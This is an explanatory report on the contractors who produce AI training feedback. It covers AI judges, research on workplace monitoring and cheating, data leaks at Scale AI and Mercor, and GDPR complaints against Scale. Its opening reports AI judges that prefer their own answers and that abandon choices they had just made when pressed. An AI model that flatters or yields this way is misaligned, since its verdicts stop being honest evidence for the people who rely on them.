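Developers can also replace contractors' ratings with those of an AI judge, an approach known as AI feedback. It is much cheaper. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers and estimated that human ratings would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. AI judges can also be more consistent than people because they don't get tired.

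The accuracy of AI judges depends heavily on the task. The three leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were right about 92% of the time on a general set of comparisons but only 71% on a set about safety. Judges can also be easily persuaded. Wu pressed a range of models to abandon choices they had just made, and the median model did so 91% of the time. These were mostly older models, and a developer can avoid the problem by not arguing with its judges, but the result shows that a model's stated preference isn't always stable.

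Pombal and colleagues found that using a panel of different judges reduces self-preference but does not remove it. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by having models compare answers on separate qualities instead of giving one overall verdict. Changing the type of judge may help less. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make such decisions and found that both made errors in the same places.

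A client that wants an AI's opinion is much better off buying it openly than getting it from a contractor who passes it off as their own. If it buys openly, it can choose the model, test it on trusted answers, look for bias and count its votes correctly. When a contractor secretly uses a chatbot, the client pays for human work and treats the answer as independent human evidence. Platforms therefore have good reason to care about undisclosed use even when the chatbot's answers are as accurate as a person's.

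### Using a chatbot without copying it

Chatbots can improve human labels if people use them to find problems instead of answers. Duolingo, the language-learning company, had about 195,000 short texts with labels describing who might say them, such as a child, a parent or a vegetarian. The labels were inconsistent, partly because the instructions were too general. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company fixed some of the labels.

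The team first showed GPT-4o examples of labelled texts and asked it what patterns the annotators seemed to follow. Language experts reviewed its suggestions and rewrote the instructions. For example, "This is a vegetarian restaurant" no longer counted as something only a vegetarian would say. The team then had a model label some of the texts and oversampled those where its labels differed from the original ones, because either the label was wrong or the instructions were unclear.

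People then relabelled the selected texts before anyone considered the model's answer. Afterwards, a senior expert reviewed some of the disagreements and kept the person's label unless there was clear evidence against it. This order avoids much of the problem in Schroeder's experiment, where people saw the suggestions first.

The new labels sometimes differed greatly from the old ones. Labels for the speaker's gender matched closely in Japanese and Italian but hardly at all in English and Chinese, because annotators had inferred gender in different ways. The team didn't test whether experts could have improved the instructions as much without GPT-4o. But a platform could easily copy the method by asking Dana's reviewer to score her rubric first, then showing the reviewer what a chatbot would have flagged, and saving both the first answer and any changes.

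## Whether monitoring improves or harms the work

Saving a reviewer's first answer and every later change is a form of monitoring, and reviewers may work differently when they know about it. No public study compares the quality of human feedback data under different levels of monitoring. The nearest evidence comes from call centres, offices, laboratories and small online tasks, where researchers mostly measured output, stress or cheating, and rarely the judgement that AI developers pay for.

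### Averages across many workplaces

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled 73 samples covering 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples. Both report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

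| Correlation with monitoring | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 version | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.11 on tasks, 0.05 overall | −0.01 |
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Behaviour that harms the employer | No separate figure | 0.09 |

These effects are small. With a correlation of 0.11, a randomly chosen monitored worker would outperform a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring had no effect. With the higher of the two stress figures, the monitored worker would be more stressed than the unmonitored one about 61% of the time.

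Even the small gain in performance looks doubtful. Ravid's team published the final version of its review in 2023. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) lists it among three recent reviews that found more stress but no consistent improvement in performance.

König (2024) suggests in *Electronic Monitoring at Work* that an average near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. In the 2020 figures, the estimated effect on task performance ranged from about −0.12 in some settings to 0.26 in others. The employer's stated purpose may explain part of this variation. The correlation was 0.20 when employers monitored for administrative or safety reasons, 0.08 when they wanted to appraise performance or prevent losses, and −0.05 when they gave no reason. Each of these three figures comes from only eight to eleven samples, so the differences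 could be due to chance. Stress was higher under monitoring whatever the purpose.

The link between monitoring and harmful behaviour, such as wasting the employer's resources, is hard to interpret. Monitoring might provoke misconduct, but a company that has had trouble with theft is also more likely to install cameras.

### Experiments on cheating

An experiment can separate these explanations. In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those who were monitored took more unapproved breaks, stole more office equipment and more often worked slowly on purpose. The team then asked another 200 employees to complete some tasks, told half that they would be monitored electronically, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who were told they would be monitored cheated more.

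The monitored participants were also more likely to say that the person overseeing the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. The researchers think people who feel watched take less responsibility for their own conduct and so become more willing to break their own moral rules. They don't report in their article how much more the monitored group cheated. With about 100 people in each group, only a fairly large difference would be distinguishable from chance.

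A much bigger experiment on Mechanical Turk had the opposite result. Burbano and Chiles (2022), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, analysed the work of 3,907 people they had hired to enter information on five websites. Workers could earn a bonus by phoning the websites' owners to leave a scripted voicemail (10 cents) or get answers to a market research survey (25 cents). The researchers secretly owned the websites and the phone numbers, so they knew who had really done the work.

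Half of the workers received a warning that the employer might check a random selection of jobs. Some workers also read a message about the employer's code of ethics, or about its social and environmental values. The table shows the share of workers in each group who claimed a bonus for a call they hadn't made.

| Message about values | No warning | Warning of checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.9% |
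| Code of ethics | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Social and environmental values | 8.7% | 6.0% |

The warning alone cut false claims by about a third. The code of ethics did nearly as well, and using both was no better than using either alone. The warning did less to stop workers from skipping a website and saying they had filled it in, perhaps because they doubted that an employer could check entries on someone else's website. The rate fell from 22.0% to 19.8%, which could be chance.

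The warning that deterred cheating also reduced the share of workers who agreed that the employer trusted its workers, to 72.3%, compared with 78.1% among those who did not receive it. In the experiment, people with degrees were more likely to cheat than people without, which gives platforms a reason not to exempt their best-educated contractors from checks.

The findings of the two experiments can both be true. Burbano and Chiles threatened to check the specific thing that people could lie about, and liars stood to lose their pay. Thiel and colleagues, who told people more generally that they were under surveillance, accept that targeted monitoring can deter a specific offence, such as theft by restaurant staff. A platform that rechecks a random sample of rubrics is doing something similar to the Mechanical Turk experiment. Capturing every contractor's screen once a minute is more like the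 general surveillance that seems to have backfired.

People also differ in how much monitoring they need. *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a field experiment with telemarketers who earned bonuses for collecting pledges. The company deducted pledges it couldn't confirm, then understated the deductions so that monitoring seemed weaker. Cheating increased overall, but a substantial number of employees cheated no more than before.

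### Effects on effort

Visible monitoring can also improve honest work. In *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work* (2020), Jensen, Lyons and colleagues made monitors' activity more noticeable to remote workers in Kenya, without changing their pay or the monitoring technology. The workers did better on parts of the task that didn't directly affect their pay. *The Invisible Eye?* (Bhave, 2014) found that more frequent monitoring in call centres went with better performance, though managers who monitor often may also be more attentive in other ways.

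In another field experiment, described in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, Belot and Schröder (2016) found that monitoring improved the quality of work only when it came with harsh incentives. With or without those incentives, it made people less punctual, apparently in retaliation. About a tenth of participants stole, and monitoring made no difference to that.

People may respond differently to software than to a manager. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling paid 244 people, nearly all of them students in Vienna, to drag sliders to the middle of a line. In some rounds, participants earned nothing unless they placed a minimum number correctly. Output rose when another participant imposed the minimum, but not when an algorithm did. But people controlled by another participant were less likely to trust that participant with any money in a later game. Platforms that automate their checks may therefore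 cause less resentment but get little extra effort.

Dragging sliders under a set minimum is very different from writing a rubric while your screen is recorded. Some of the earlier research that Dorner and Fellner-Röhling summarise found that highly motivated workers cut their effort more than others when employers controlled them, and that people with high cognitive ability reacted worse to limits on their time and flexibility. If lawyers and chemists on expert platforms respond the same way, close control would do the most harm to the work of the contractors whom platforms most want to keep.

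### How scores could distort judgement

The same research summary describes experiments in which workers did better on what the employer measured and worse on what it didn't. Platforms can easily measure typing, time and agreement, but none of these is the same as good judgement.

Activity scores count reading as idle time, so they could reduce careful contractors' pay. At Mercor's average of $90 an hour, Dana would lose $60 if a reviewer deducted 40 minutes she spent reading a lease. She could protect herself by skimming the lease, which would make her rubric worse, or by scrolling through pages she had already read, which would make the log misleading. No public experiment shows how much activity scores change the rubrics or ratings contractors submit.

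Testimony about timers is more direct. The TELUS worker, for example, said she could keep her full hourly rate on long videos only by guessing. Workers in other industries describe a similar problem. In *It's Always a Losing Game* (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2025), a Reddit user explains that employers in warehouses, delivery and call centres compare each worker with the average. Slower workers then sacrifice quality to catch up, which raises the average speed and puts everyone under more pressure.

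A platform could cause the same spiral by basing its time limits on contractors' past work. Suppose half the contractors take ten minutes over a task and half take thirty, and the platform sets the limit at the average, twenty. If the slower half cut their time to twenty minutes, the average falls to fifteen. If the platform then updates the limit, it would penalise the same people again, even if the task needs thirty minutes.

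Judging by the testimony, tight timers probably lower quality, perhaps most on close comparisons, where wrong labels did the most harm in Wu's experiments. But nobody has published a measurement of how timers affect feedback data.

Agreement scores can penalise raters who honestly disagree with the majority. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30%, including Dana, prefer B. If she says B, a randomly chosen colleague will agree with her 30% of the time, but the rate rises to 70% if she says A because she expects most people to choose it.

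Over many comparisons like this one, a typical honest rater would agree with a random colleague 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A rater who always guessed the majority's choice correctly would agree 70% of the time. A platform that removed everyone with an agreement rate below 60% would tend to lose honest raters and keep the guessers.

The client's reward model would also learn a stronger preference than people really have. If half of the minority switched to A, 85% of the labels would favour it. The score gap implied by the Bradley-Terry formula would double, from 0.85 to 1.73. Agreement between raters would rise from 58% to about 75%, so the platform's quality figures would look better.

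This arithmetic shows why contractors might guess the majority's answer, but not that they do. To do so, they would have to know that agreement affected their work and be able to predict others' choices. A contractor who loses tasks after a few disagreements might start trying, but one who never sees a score has less reason to and less chance to learn what the majority likes.

### How workers respond

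Sum and colleagues analysed 200 Reddit posts about workplace surveillance and interviewed ten people from various industries. Some workers complained to one another, while others hid what they were doing, used technical tricks, deliberately worked slowly or quit. The researchers left out forums devoted to one company or industry, including one for Mechanical Turk, so the study doesn't show how common these responses are among AI contractors. More than a third of the posts came from a forum called r/antiwork, whose users probably dislike surveillance more than most people do.

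*Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* reports on a three-wave survey of 435 European crowdworkers, who do tasks online. Surveillance reduced their trust and sense of fairness and increased their privacy concerns, and these attitudes influenced whether they intended to comply or resist. Trust and sense of fairness fell further when workers felt that the system took their behaviour out of context. A lawyer might well feel this way if the system counts reading as idleness. The survey measured intentions, so it can't show whether anyone's work got worse.

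If honest people evaded monitoring, cheats would be harder to find. If Dana moves the mouse while she reads, her activity log will look more like that of someone who is pretending to work. Quitting could do more lasting harm, because the contractors with the best alternatives can leave most easily. But platforms may be able to persuade some people to accept monitoring by paying them more. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite a study in which women were more likely to take monitored work when it paid better.

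### Alternatives to closer monitoring

A message about ethics is an alternative to monitoring that costs almost nothing, and in the Mechanical Turk experiment it reduced false claims about as much as the threat of checks. The workers in that experiment did only one short job, and the message might lose its effect on contractors who see it every day.

Fair treatment may also make monitoring less harmful. In their cheating experiment, Thiel and colleagues varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether participants received the cash they had been promised. Monitored people cheated less when they felt they were treated fairly. A platform that withholds pay without explanation could therefore encourage the cheating it is trying to stop. A prompt and credible appeal process might help for the same reason, although the experiment didn't test one.

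Explaining the monitoring may help contractors accept it, since Ravid and colleagues found that workers viewed monitoring more positively when it was more transparent and less invasive. That finding isn't evidence of better work, and monitoring seems to be stressful even when it is well explained.

The evidence on feedback is mixed. *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024) reports that performance fell and misconduct rose when supervisors used monitoring for control, and contrasts this with using it to help employees improve. But Siegel and colleagues found signs that combining monitoring with feedback or performance targets can worsen its effects on stress and job satisfaction. If Dana is told only that her quality score has dropped, she has reason to worry but doesn't know what to fix. Feedback that two graders could read her ninth criterion differently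 would show her what to change.

Training contractors for each type of task should help prevent mistakes that monitoring can't, such as those caused by different readings of a vague rule. Many data workers say their training is poor, but none of these studies tests better training against closer monitoring. Hourly pay is also untested as a replacement, and it rewards contractors who leave the timer running. A platform could instead pay a fixed fee per task, based on how long careful contractors need for it, and let people request more time for unusually hard tasks.

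### A test that platforms could run

A platform could run its own experiment on how monitoring affects its data. It would randomly assign contractors on the same project to different conditions, such as no screen recording, random checks of finished work, or a screenshot every minute. Experts who didn't know which group a contractor was in could then judge the work. Comparing monitored projects with unmonitored ones wouldn't be enough, because the tasks differ and contractors who object to Outlier's screen-monitoring tool can choose projects without it.

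About 3,000 ratings per group, each checked against a trusted answer, would usually be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77%. The platform would need more if each contractor supplied many of the ratings, because one person's mistakes tend to be alike. It should also record who quits, or a group could appear to improve only because its least happy members had left.

A small change in quality could decide whether monitoring is worth paying for. In the earlier example of $300 rubrics, if one unchecked rubric in ten is fake, monitoring leaves the client $4 better off per rubric. That gain would disappear if honest rubrics lost 1.4% of their value. If one in five is fake, honest rubrics would have to lose almost 12% of their value before the client was better off without monitoring.

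## Where leaks have come from

A client might accept slightly worse rubrics if monitoring contractors protected its secrets better. Scale AI says it monitors contractors partly for confidentiality, and Mercor says its monitoring protects clients too. How far this justifies the monitoring depends on how often contractors are the source of leaks. Contractors weren't responsible for the two largest cases on public record. Scale left its own files open to anyone with a link, and hackers broke into Mercor.

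### Scale AI's public documents

The Scale files that labelled workers as cheating were among the 85 public Google Docs that Business Insider described in June 2025. Scale had used such documents to run projects for Google, Meta and xAI. Anyone with the link could edit some of them, according to TechRepublic. At least seven were confidential manuals for Google's work, which described Bard's weaknesses, such as difficulty with complex questions, and told contractors how to address them. Meta's files included labelled audio clips for training a chatbot to speak and standards for how expressive it should sound. Other files described at least ten xAI projects, including "Project Xylophone", a set of 700 prompts for improving conversation on a wide range of topics. Scale had tried to hide clients' names, but some files still carried Google's branding.

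The documents also exposed information about thousands of contractors. Spreadsheets listed their private Gmail addresses next to labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating", so a contractor could be publicly accused of cheating without knowing it. One file was called "Good and Bad Folks" and another "move all cheating taskers". Others recorded pay disputes.

Scale said it was investigating and had stopped all users from sharing documents publicly from its systems. If changing that setting was enough to close the leak, monitoring the contractors would not have prevented it, because a screen recorder would only have shown them opening files that Scale had told them to read. Contractors knew how easy the files were to open and called the system "incredibly janky", so a simple way to report security problems might have helped more.

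The harm from the leak is hard to estimate. Google Docs doesn't identify people who open a public link without signing in, so Scale may never learn who read the files. Several clients were moving away from Scale that month, but Meta's investment is a more likely reason than the leak, and OpenAI had already been reducing its work with Scale for months.

### The attack on Mercor

The attack on Mercor in March 2026 began with LiteLLM, a free library that programmers use to connect their software to AI services. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM to collect login credentials. In a supply-chain attack like this one, hackers compromise a product that many companies install instead of breaking into each company separately. Programmers typically download LiteLLM millions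 of times a day. The malicious code was removed within a few hours of its discovery, but Mercor says it was one of thousands of companies affected.

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to contractors dated 25 June, says the malware let an intruder into some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March. The intruder downloaded personal data. Mercor says it detected and blocked the activity quickly, but six days is long enough to copy four terabytes at an average of about 62 megabits a second, which many home broadband connections can manage.

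A group calling itself Lapsus$ claimed to have taken four terabytes of data and posted samples online. Benzinga reports that researchers dispute the group's link to the attack, because several criminal groups now use the Lapsus$ name. The claimed total matches the sizes given in a class action summarised in *Mercor Data Breach* by Hausfeld, one of the law firms that brought the case. Those sizes come from public reporting and may rest on the hackers' own claims, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

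| What the lawsuit says the hackers took | Size | Other public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CVs, contact details and Social Security numbers | 211 GB | Mercor offered the people affected two years of credit monitoring |
| Interview recordings and identity documents | About 3 TB | The hackers posted two videos that seem to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI |
| Source code and internal data | 939 GB | The hackers posted what looked like Slack messages and internal tickets |
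| Screenshots taken by Insightful | No separate figure | None |

The evidence that interviews were stolen is therefore stronger than the evidence that screenshots were. Mercor told each recipient by letter what the intruder had downloaded, but those details are blank in the copy that Massachusetts published. Reports that screenshots leaked remain allegations until Mercor confirms them or someone produces an example.

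In its public update on the attack, Mercor (2026) said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. The update gave no figure, but a State of Indiana list of data breaches puts the total number of victims at 21,677, including 238 in Indiana. That is less than half a percent of five million, though most of the five million may only have registered or applied. The total is large compared with the roughly 30,000 professionals who work on Mercor's projects in a typical week.

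An earlier lawsuit put the number at more than 40,000, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), but it was filed before Mercor had finished its investigation. The official count could still leave out some people whose data the hackers took. State breach-notification laws in the US generally cover particular kinds of information, such as Social Security numbers, so someone who lost only a screenshot might not be counted.

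The hackers' own figures also suggest that they stole video of a minority of applicants. Nolan equates a terabyte with about 1,000 hours of video, so three terabytes would hold about 3,000 hours, or 9,000 twenty-minute interviews. The number would be higher if the video was more heavily compressed and lower if identity documents took up some of the space.

Meta reacted most strongly. It paused all work with Mercor indefinitely, according to AI News' *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026), a repost of Wired's report. Such pauses leave contractors without work. The Next Web reports that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. The trade publication teiss later reported, in *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, that Meta had ended the relationship. But Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it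 over the previous few months. Both statements could be true if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

Contractors began suing Mercor on 1 April, HR Dive reports, and the company faced at least seven class actions by late April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. The plaintiffs object to weak security and also allege that Mercor shared monitoring data with clients and trained AI models on recorded job interviews. Mercor calls the claims speculative and says it complies with all relevant laws.

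The hackers entered through software that Mercor had installed, so closer supervision of contractors wouldn't have kept them out. Mercor's list of improvements includes checking the outside software it depends on, changing its credentials regularly and monitoring its systems around the clock. This monitoring is meant to detect intruders on the company's servers, not to track whether contractors are working.

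### An executive who changed employers

In September 2025 Scale sued Mercor and a former Scale executive in a federal court in California, alleging that they had stolen trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025) describes the executive as Scale's former head of engagement management. According to the lawsuit, he copied more than 100 documents, including strategies for winning and keeping customers, to a personal Google Drive while in contact with Mercor.

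Scale also alleges that the former executive downloaded many of the files the day after meeting Mercor's chief executive, and pitched Mercor to an important customer while still working for Scale. Particle.news' *Scale AI Sues Ex-Employee and Rival Mercor Over Alleged Theft* reports that Mercor denied misusing anything, and that the former executive apologised but said he had meant no harm. His apology makes it more likely that some files left Scale, but it doesn't show that Mercor used them.

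If Scale is right, one manager took information that thousands of contractors could not have pieced together. Dana knows only her own tasks and the codename "Lantern", while a manager who looks after the client knows who it is, what it plans to buy and which rival it might turn to. Recording Dana's screen would not help against that manager, but an alert when an employee copies a hundred files to a personal account might.

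In a separate case between two AI developers, a federal judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had encouraged new recruits to steal xAI's trade secrets. The judge held that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

### Files from past jobs

Expert platforms depend on what people learned in earlier jobs. The platform hired Dana for her nine years as a housing lawyer. On some projects, contractors are also asked for documents from those jobs. Those on the OpenAI project run through Handshake AI were reportedly asked for Word documents, PowerPoint presentations, Excel spreadsheets and code repositories, according to RTÉ. Such files are useful because they show what professional work looks like, including the odd formatting and half-explained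 assumptions that an invented example would leave out.

The contractor often has no right to share documents from earlier jobs. A letter that Dana wrote to a tenant contains the tenant's private affairs, and the firm she wrote it for never agreed to its use in training a chatbot. Deleting the tenant's name may not be enough, because the address, the size of the deposit and the date the building changed hands could still identify the case. Dana could ask her old firm for permission, but her agreement with the platform may prevent her from explaining what the letter is for.

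Here the information leaks to the AI developer, and the former employer may never find out. The lawsuits against Mercor include a related claim that it trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Screen monitoring could make the problem worse, because if a contractor also has an ordinary job, the software might capture a message from that employer.

A platform that monitored uploads would see contractors doing what the project asked. It could prevent more harm by requiring contractors to show that a file's owner agreed, or by paying people to make new files. Dana could write a realistic letter to an imaginary tenant in an afternoon. It would be less authentic than a real letter, but it wouldn't reveal anyone's secrets.

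### What contractors themselves reveal

The best-documented disclosures by contractors are to journalists and researchers. Google's raters described their work to Bloomberg, which also saw their instructions and three-minute deadlines. Contractors on Outlier let researchers analyse their browser traffic. Clients may regard these disclosures as breaches of confidentiality, but without them the public would know little about how workers judge medical advice in a hurry. Monitoring that stopped them would protect some legitimate secrets but also hide some bad practices.

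Cheating with a chatbot can also be a leak. A contractor who pastes a confidential task into ChatGPT sends it to OpenAI, which may compete with the client. Whether OpenAI could use the task depends partly on the account's privacy settings, and someone would have to notice it among a vast number of ordinary messages. One pasted question reveals little, but hundreds from the same project might reveal what a rival was working on.

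Platforms can also create the same exposure. When Scale assigned contractors to improve Bard's answers using ChatGPT, anyone who pasted a Bard answer into ChatGPT sent Google's material to OpenAI on Scale's instructions.

Traded accounts are another risk. Someone who buys an Outlier account can read a client's manual without having signed any agreement with Outlier. AlgorithmWatch found people advertising such accounts, but did not show that any buyer passed on a client's secrets. Repeated face checks address this risk more directly than screenshots do and need not record anything about the work.

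Public cases probably make contractors look safer than they are. Companies often have to report the theft of personal data, but a contractor who describes a project to a rival over lunch leaves no public record. Leaks are also more likely on large projects, because more people could be the source. If each of 500 contractors has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the instructions during a project, the chance that at least one of them does is 39%. If monitoring halved each person's risk, that chance would fall to 22%, a reduction that a client might well consider worth paying for.

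Nobody has published evidence that monitoring has such a large effect. A screen recorder can't catch someone who photographs the screen with a phone or remembers the instructions. Platforms could reduce the damage from leaks without recording anyone, by showing contractors only the parts of a manual they need and closing their access when they leave a project.

### Monitoring companies that share workers' data

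Monitoring software can itself send information to outsiders. Researchers from Northeastern, Vanderbilt and the University of California, Berkeley tested nine widely used products for *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026). They signed up as an employer, set up each product, logged in as a worker and captured the data the product sent out (Bussewitz, *Your boss’s monitoring app didn’t just watch you*, 2026).

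All nine shared information that could identify workers, such as names, email addresses and employers. The researchers counted 121 instances, with recipients including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the advertising company AppLovin. Of these, 104 occurred in web browsers and 39 in phone apps, with some in both. Email addresses went to as many as six outside companies. Data brokers can use an email address to look up a person's home address and phone number.

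The products also sent details of workers' online activity, such as IP addresses, device information and pages visited, to 145 outside domains. Each product sent data to between 14 and 54 of them. One domain belonged to Yandex, the Russian search company. Some recipients had an ordinary purpose, such as Stripe, which a product may need to process payments. But only two of the nine companies, Hubstaff and Time Doctor, publicly named any of the outside companies that received workers' data, and their lists were incomplete.

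The finding applies to people who train AI models, because Outlier contractors and xAI's tutors have had to use Hubstaff. Neither the researchers nor Bussewitz names Insightful, which Mercor uses, among the nine. The data the researchers describe doesn't include screenshots or clients' tasks, so the study is better evidence of a privacy problem than of leaked AI secrets. Managers' accounts produced 76 of the 121 instances, which suggests that some employers who bought the software didn't know what it shared about them.

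These transfers happen while the software is working normally, as with the advertising trackers on Outlier. Monitoring contractors more closely with the same products would therefore produce more of these transfers.

### Stored recordings as a target

Recording contractors' screens can also create a second copy of clients' secrets. Mercor says the attack had little effect on client information because many clients run projects on their own platforms. Tasks done there may never reach Mercor's servers, but a screenshot copies whatever the contractor has open, including the client's instructions and its model's mistakes. Anyone who breaks into wherever the screenshots are stored can then read some of the client's secrets without attacking the client.

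A thief who stole a collection of screenshots would also get material from many contractors at once, and it might cover every project on the platform, whereas Dana can leak only what she has seen. The screenshots may show part of a client's unpublished test on a chemist's screen, as well as private information such as a bank balance.

Contractors can change a stolen password, but they can't change the face shown in an interview recording or identity document. A thief with someone's passport and a video of them talking could use both to help open an account in their name, perhaps on another platform. Data collected to stop impostors could therefore help them, although no public evidence shows that anyone has used Mercor's data this way. Mercor says it has found no sign of fraud.

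Platforms can limit these risks by collecting less data and deleting it sooner. If 30,000 contractors each work 20 hours a week and the software takes three screenshots an hour, it collects 1.8 million images a week. An intruder who stays for six days, as Mercor's did, can take about 3.3 million images if the platform deletes them after seven days, or about 95 million if it keeps them for a year.

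Deleting recordings protects less against leaks when a platform makes exceptions. Outlier and Invisible keep recordings longer when they are relevant to an investigation, which can be necessary to settle a dispute fairly. The oldest recordings on their servers may therefore be of people they suspect of cheating, including some who did nothing wrong.

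## Whether the monitoring is lawful

The law on these recordings depends heavily on where the contractor lives. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to justify each use of personal data, and it protects self-employed people as well as employees. American rules vary by state, and many only require companies to tell people that they are collecting data.

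### The five complaints against Scale AI

On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb sent two complaints to Austria's data protection authority and one each to those of France, Italy and the Netherlands. Rijo reports that noyb represents an individual Outlier worker in each case, as Article 80(1) of the GDPR allows non-profit groups to do.

All five complaints raise the same three grievances. The first is that outside trackers ran while contractors worked. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that a browser log in the Dutch case, dated 22 May 2026, shows connections to services including LinkedIn, Google and FullStory. The second is that Persona's face checks were invasive and that contractors had to repeat them without being told why. The third is that Scale ignored workers' requests for their personal data. Four workers made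 these requests between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. The GDPR gives a company one month to respond, or three if a request is complicated, so even the last deadline would have passed by the end of August.

noyb wants the regulators to investigate and consider fines. The maximum under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so a company that takes in €1 billion a year could face a fine of up to €40 million. Regulators can also order a company to stop collecting data or delete what it has, which might affect Scale more than a fine.

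The group also asks regulators to examine how Outlier assigns tasks. Thomas Le Bonniec of DiPLab told Reuters that workers had described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, or about one every seven minutes without sleep. He compared this to a 2021 case in which Italy's regulator fined the delivery company Glovo. But the GDPR doesn't ban bonuses, so noyb would have to show that Outlier used contractors' data unfairly or secretly to decide who got them.

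Four authorities are involved because Scale has no main office in the EU. If it had one, that country's regulator would normally lead the case for all of them, under a system called the one-stop shop. The Dublin address in Outlier's privacy policy belongs to Lionheart Squared, which represents Scale in dealings with Europeans, and appointing a representative doesn't give Scale an establishment in Ireland. Each worker therefore complained to the authority in their own country, and the four authorities could reach different conclusions about the same software.

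### Scale's reply and the regulators' response

Scale rejected the allegations in a statement to Reuters on 28 October. It said that it discloses its practices, requires contractors' consent to them, and uses them to prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. A spokesperson added that the screen recorder is a separate tool that contractors opt into.

Scale's privacy policy discloses much of what the complaints describe, but disclosing a practice doesn't make it lawful under the GDPR. Scale's reported statements also don't explain what happened to the four requests for data.

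By 3 November no regulator had found that Scale did anything wrong, according to Popular AI. A decision could take years. *Another Path for AI Regulation* (Le Bonniec, 2024) describes a complaint that campaigners filed in 2018 about the advertising industry's consent pop-ups. European regulators ruled the system unlawful in 2022, and the industry body then challenged the decision. Regulators can act faster. In March 2023 Italy's regulator ordered an immediate limit on ChatGPT's use of personal data, and OpenAI suspended the service there for about a month.

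Even a ruling against Scale might be hard to enforce from Europe. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports noyb's claim that Clearview, an American facial recognition company, has ignored EU decisions and not paid its fines. IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing* reports that in an earlier Austrian case, the regulator ordered Clearview to delete one complainant's data but imposed no fine or general ban. A similar ruling against Scale would help few workers other than those who complained.

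But Scale has more to lose in Europe than Clearview does. It depends on European contractors to write and check material in their languages, and AlgorithmWatch lists SAP and Accenture among Scale's past customers. If it were ordered to stop monitoring people in France, Scale would have to change the software or stop offering them that work.

### Necessity and consent

The GDPR gives companies a choice of legal grounds for using personal data, and they must tell people which one they rely on. Scale needs bank details to pay contractors, so it can justify collecting those by pointing to the contract. For most monitoring it relies on "legitimate interests", which involves three questions:

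1. Does the company have a lawful and genuine purpose, such as preventing fraud?
2. Does it need the data for that purpose, or would something less intrusive work about as well?
3. Do the contractor's interests outweigh the company's?

Fraud prevention easily satisfies the first test, so most disputes concern the other two. A platform that wants to stop people from selling accounts can probably justify checking which country they log in from, but recording every website they visit would be much harder to justify.

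Trackers also fall under an older set of EU rules, often called the cookie law. A website needs consent before it stores or reads information on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person asked for. Scale might argue that session replay is necessary to detect fraud, although regulators could ask why Scale needs an outside company for that. The argument doesn't work for advertising trackers, because contractors can write rubrics without them. Those trackers are therefore lawful only if contractors agreed to them and could have refused. Browser logs may help establish this, since they show whether a tracker loaded before the contractor made a choice.

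Consent is a weak basis for monitoring at work because it has to be freely given, and European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse a request from the company that pays them. Many contractors are in the same position, even if they technically run their own businesses. Scale seems to recognise the problem, since its notice about the screen recorder gives legitimate interests as its legal basis. Scale treats a contractor's click on "share" in the browser as technical permission to capture the screen, not as legal consent. Its public reply stresses consent, which doesn't match the legal argument it makes to contractors.

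### Face checks

The GDPR is stricter about biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. This includes the measurements that software takes from a face to match it with a passport photo, but not an ordinary passport photo itself. A company may not use such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and legitimate interests isn't on that list. Explicit consent is the exception most likely to fit.

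Scale's identity checks could be a serious legal problem for the company. In its September 2025 policy, Scale justifies the checks, which include facial measurements, by its legitimate interest in reducing fraud. It may also ask for explicit consent when contractors reach Persona's screen, but that consent would be valid only if they could refuse without losing their work. Scale offers an alternative to the face check but doesn't explain in the policy when contractors can use it.

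In November 2024, Italy's regulator fined Foodinho, the company that runs Glovo's deliveries there, €5 million for misusing riders' data and banned it from using facial recognition to verify their identities. The case is a warning for Scale, though not an exact parallel, because a platform that never meets its contractors may have a stronger need for remote checks than a company whose riders work in the same city every day.

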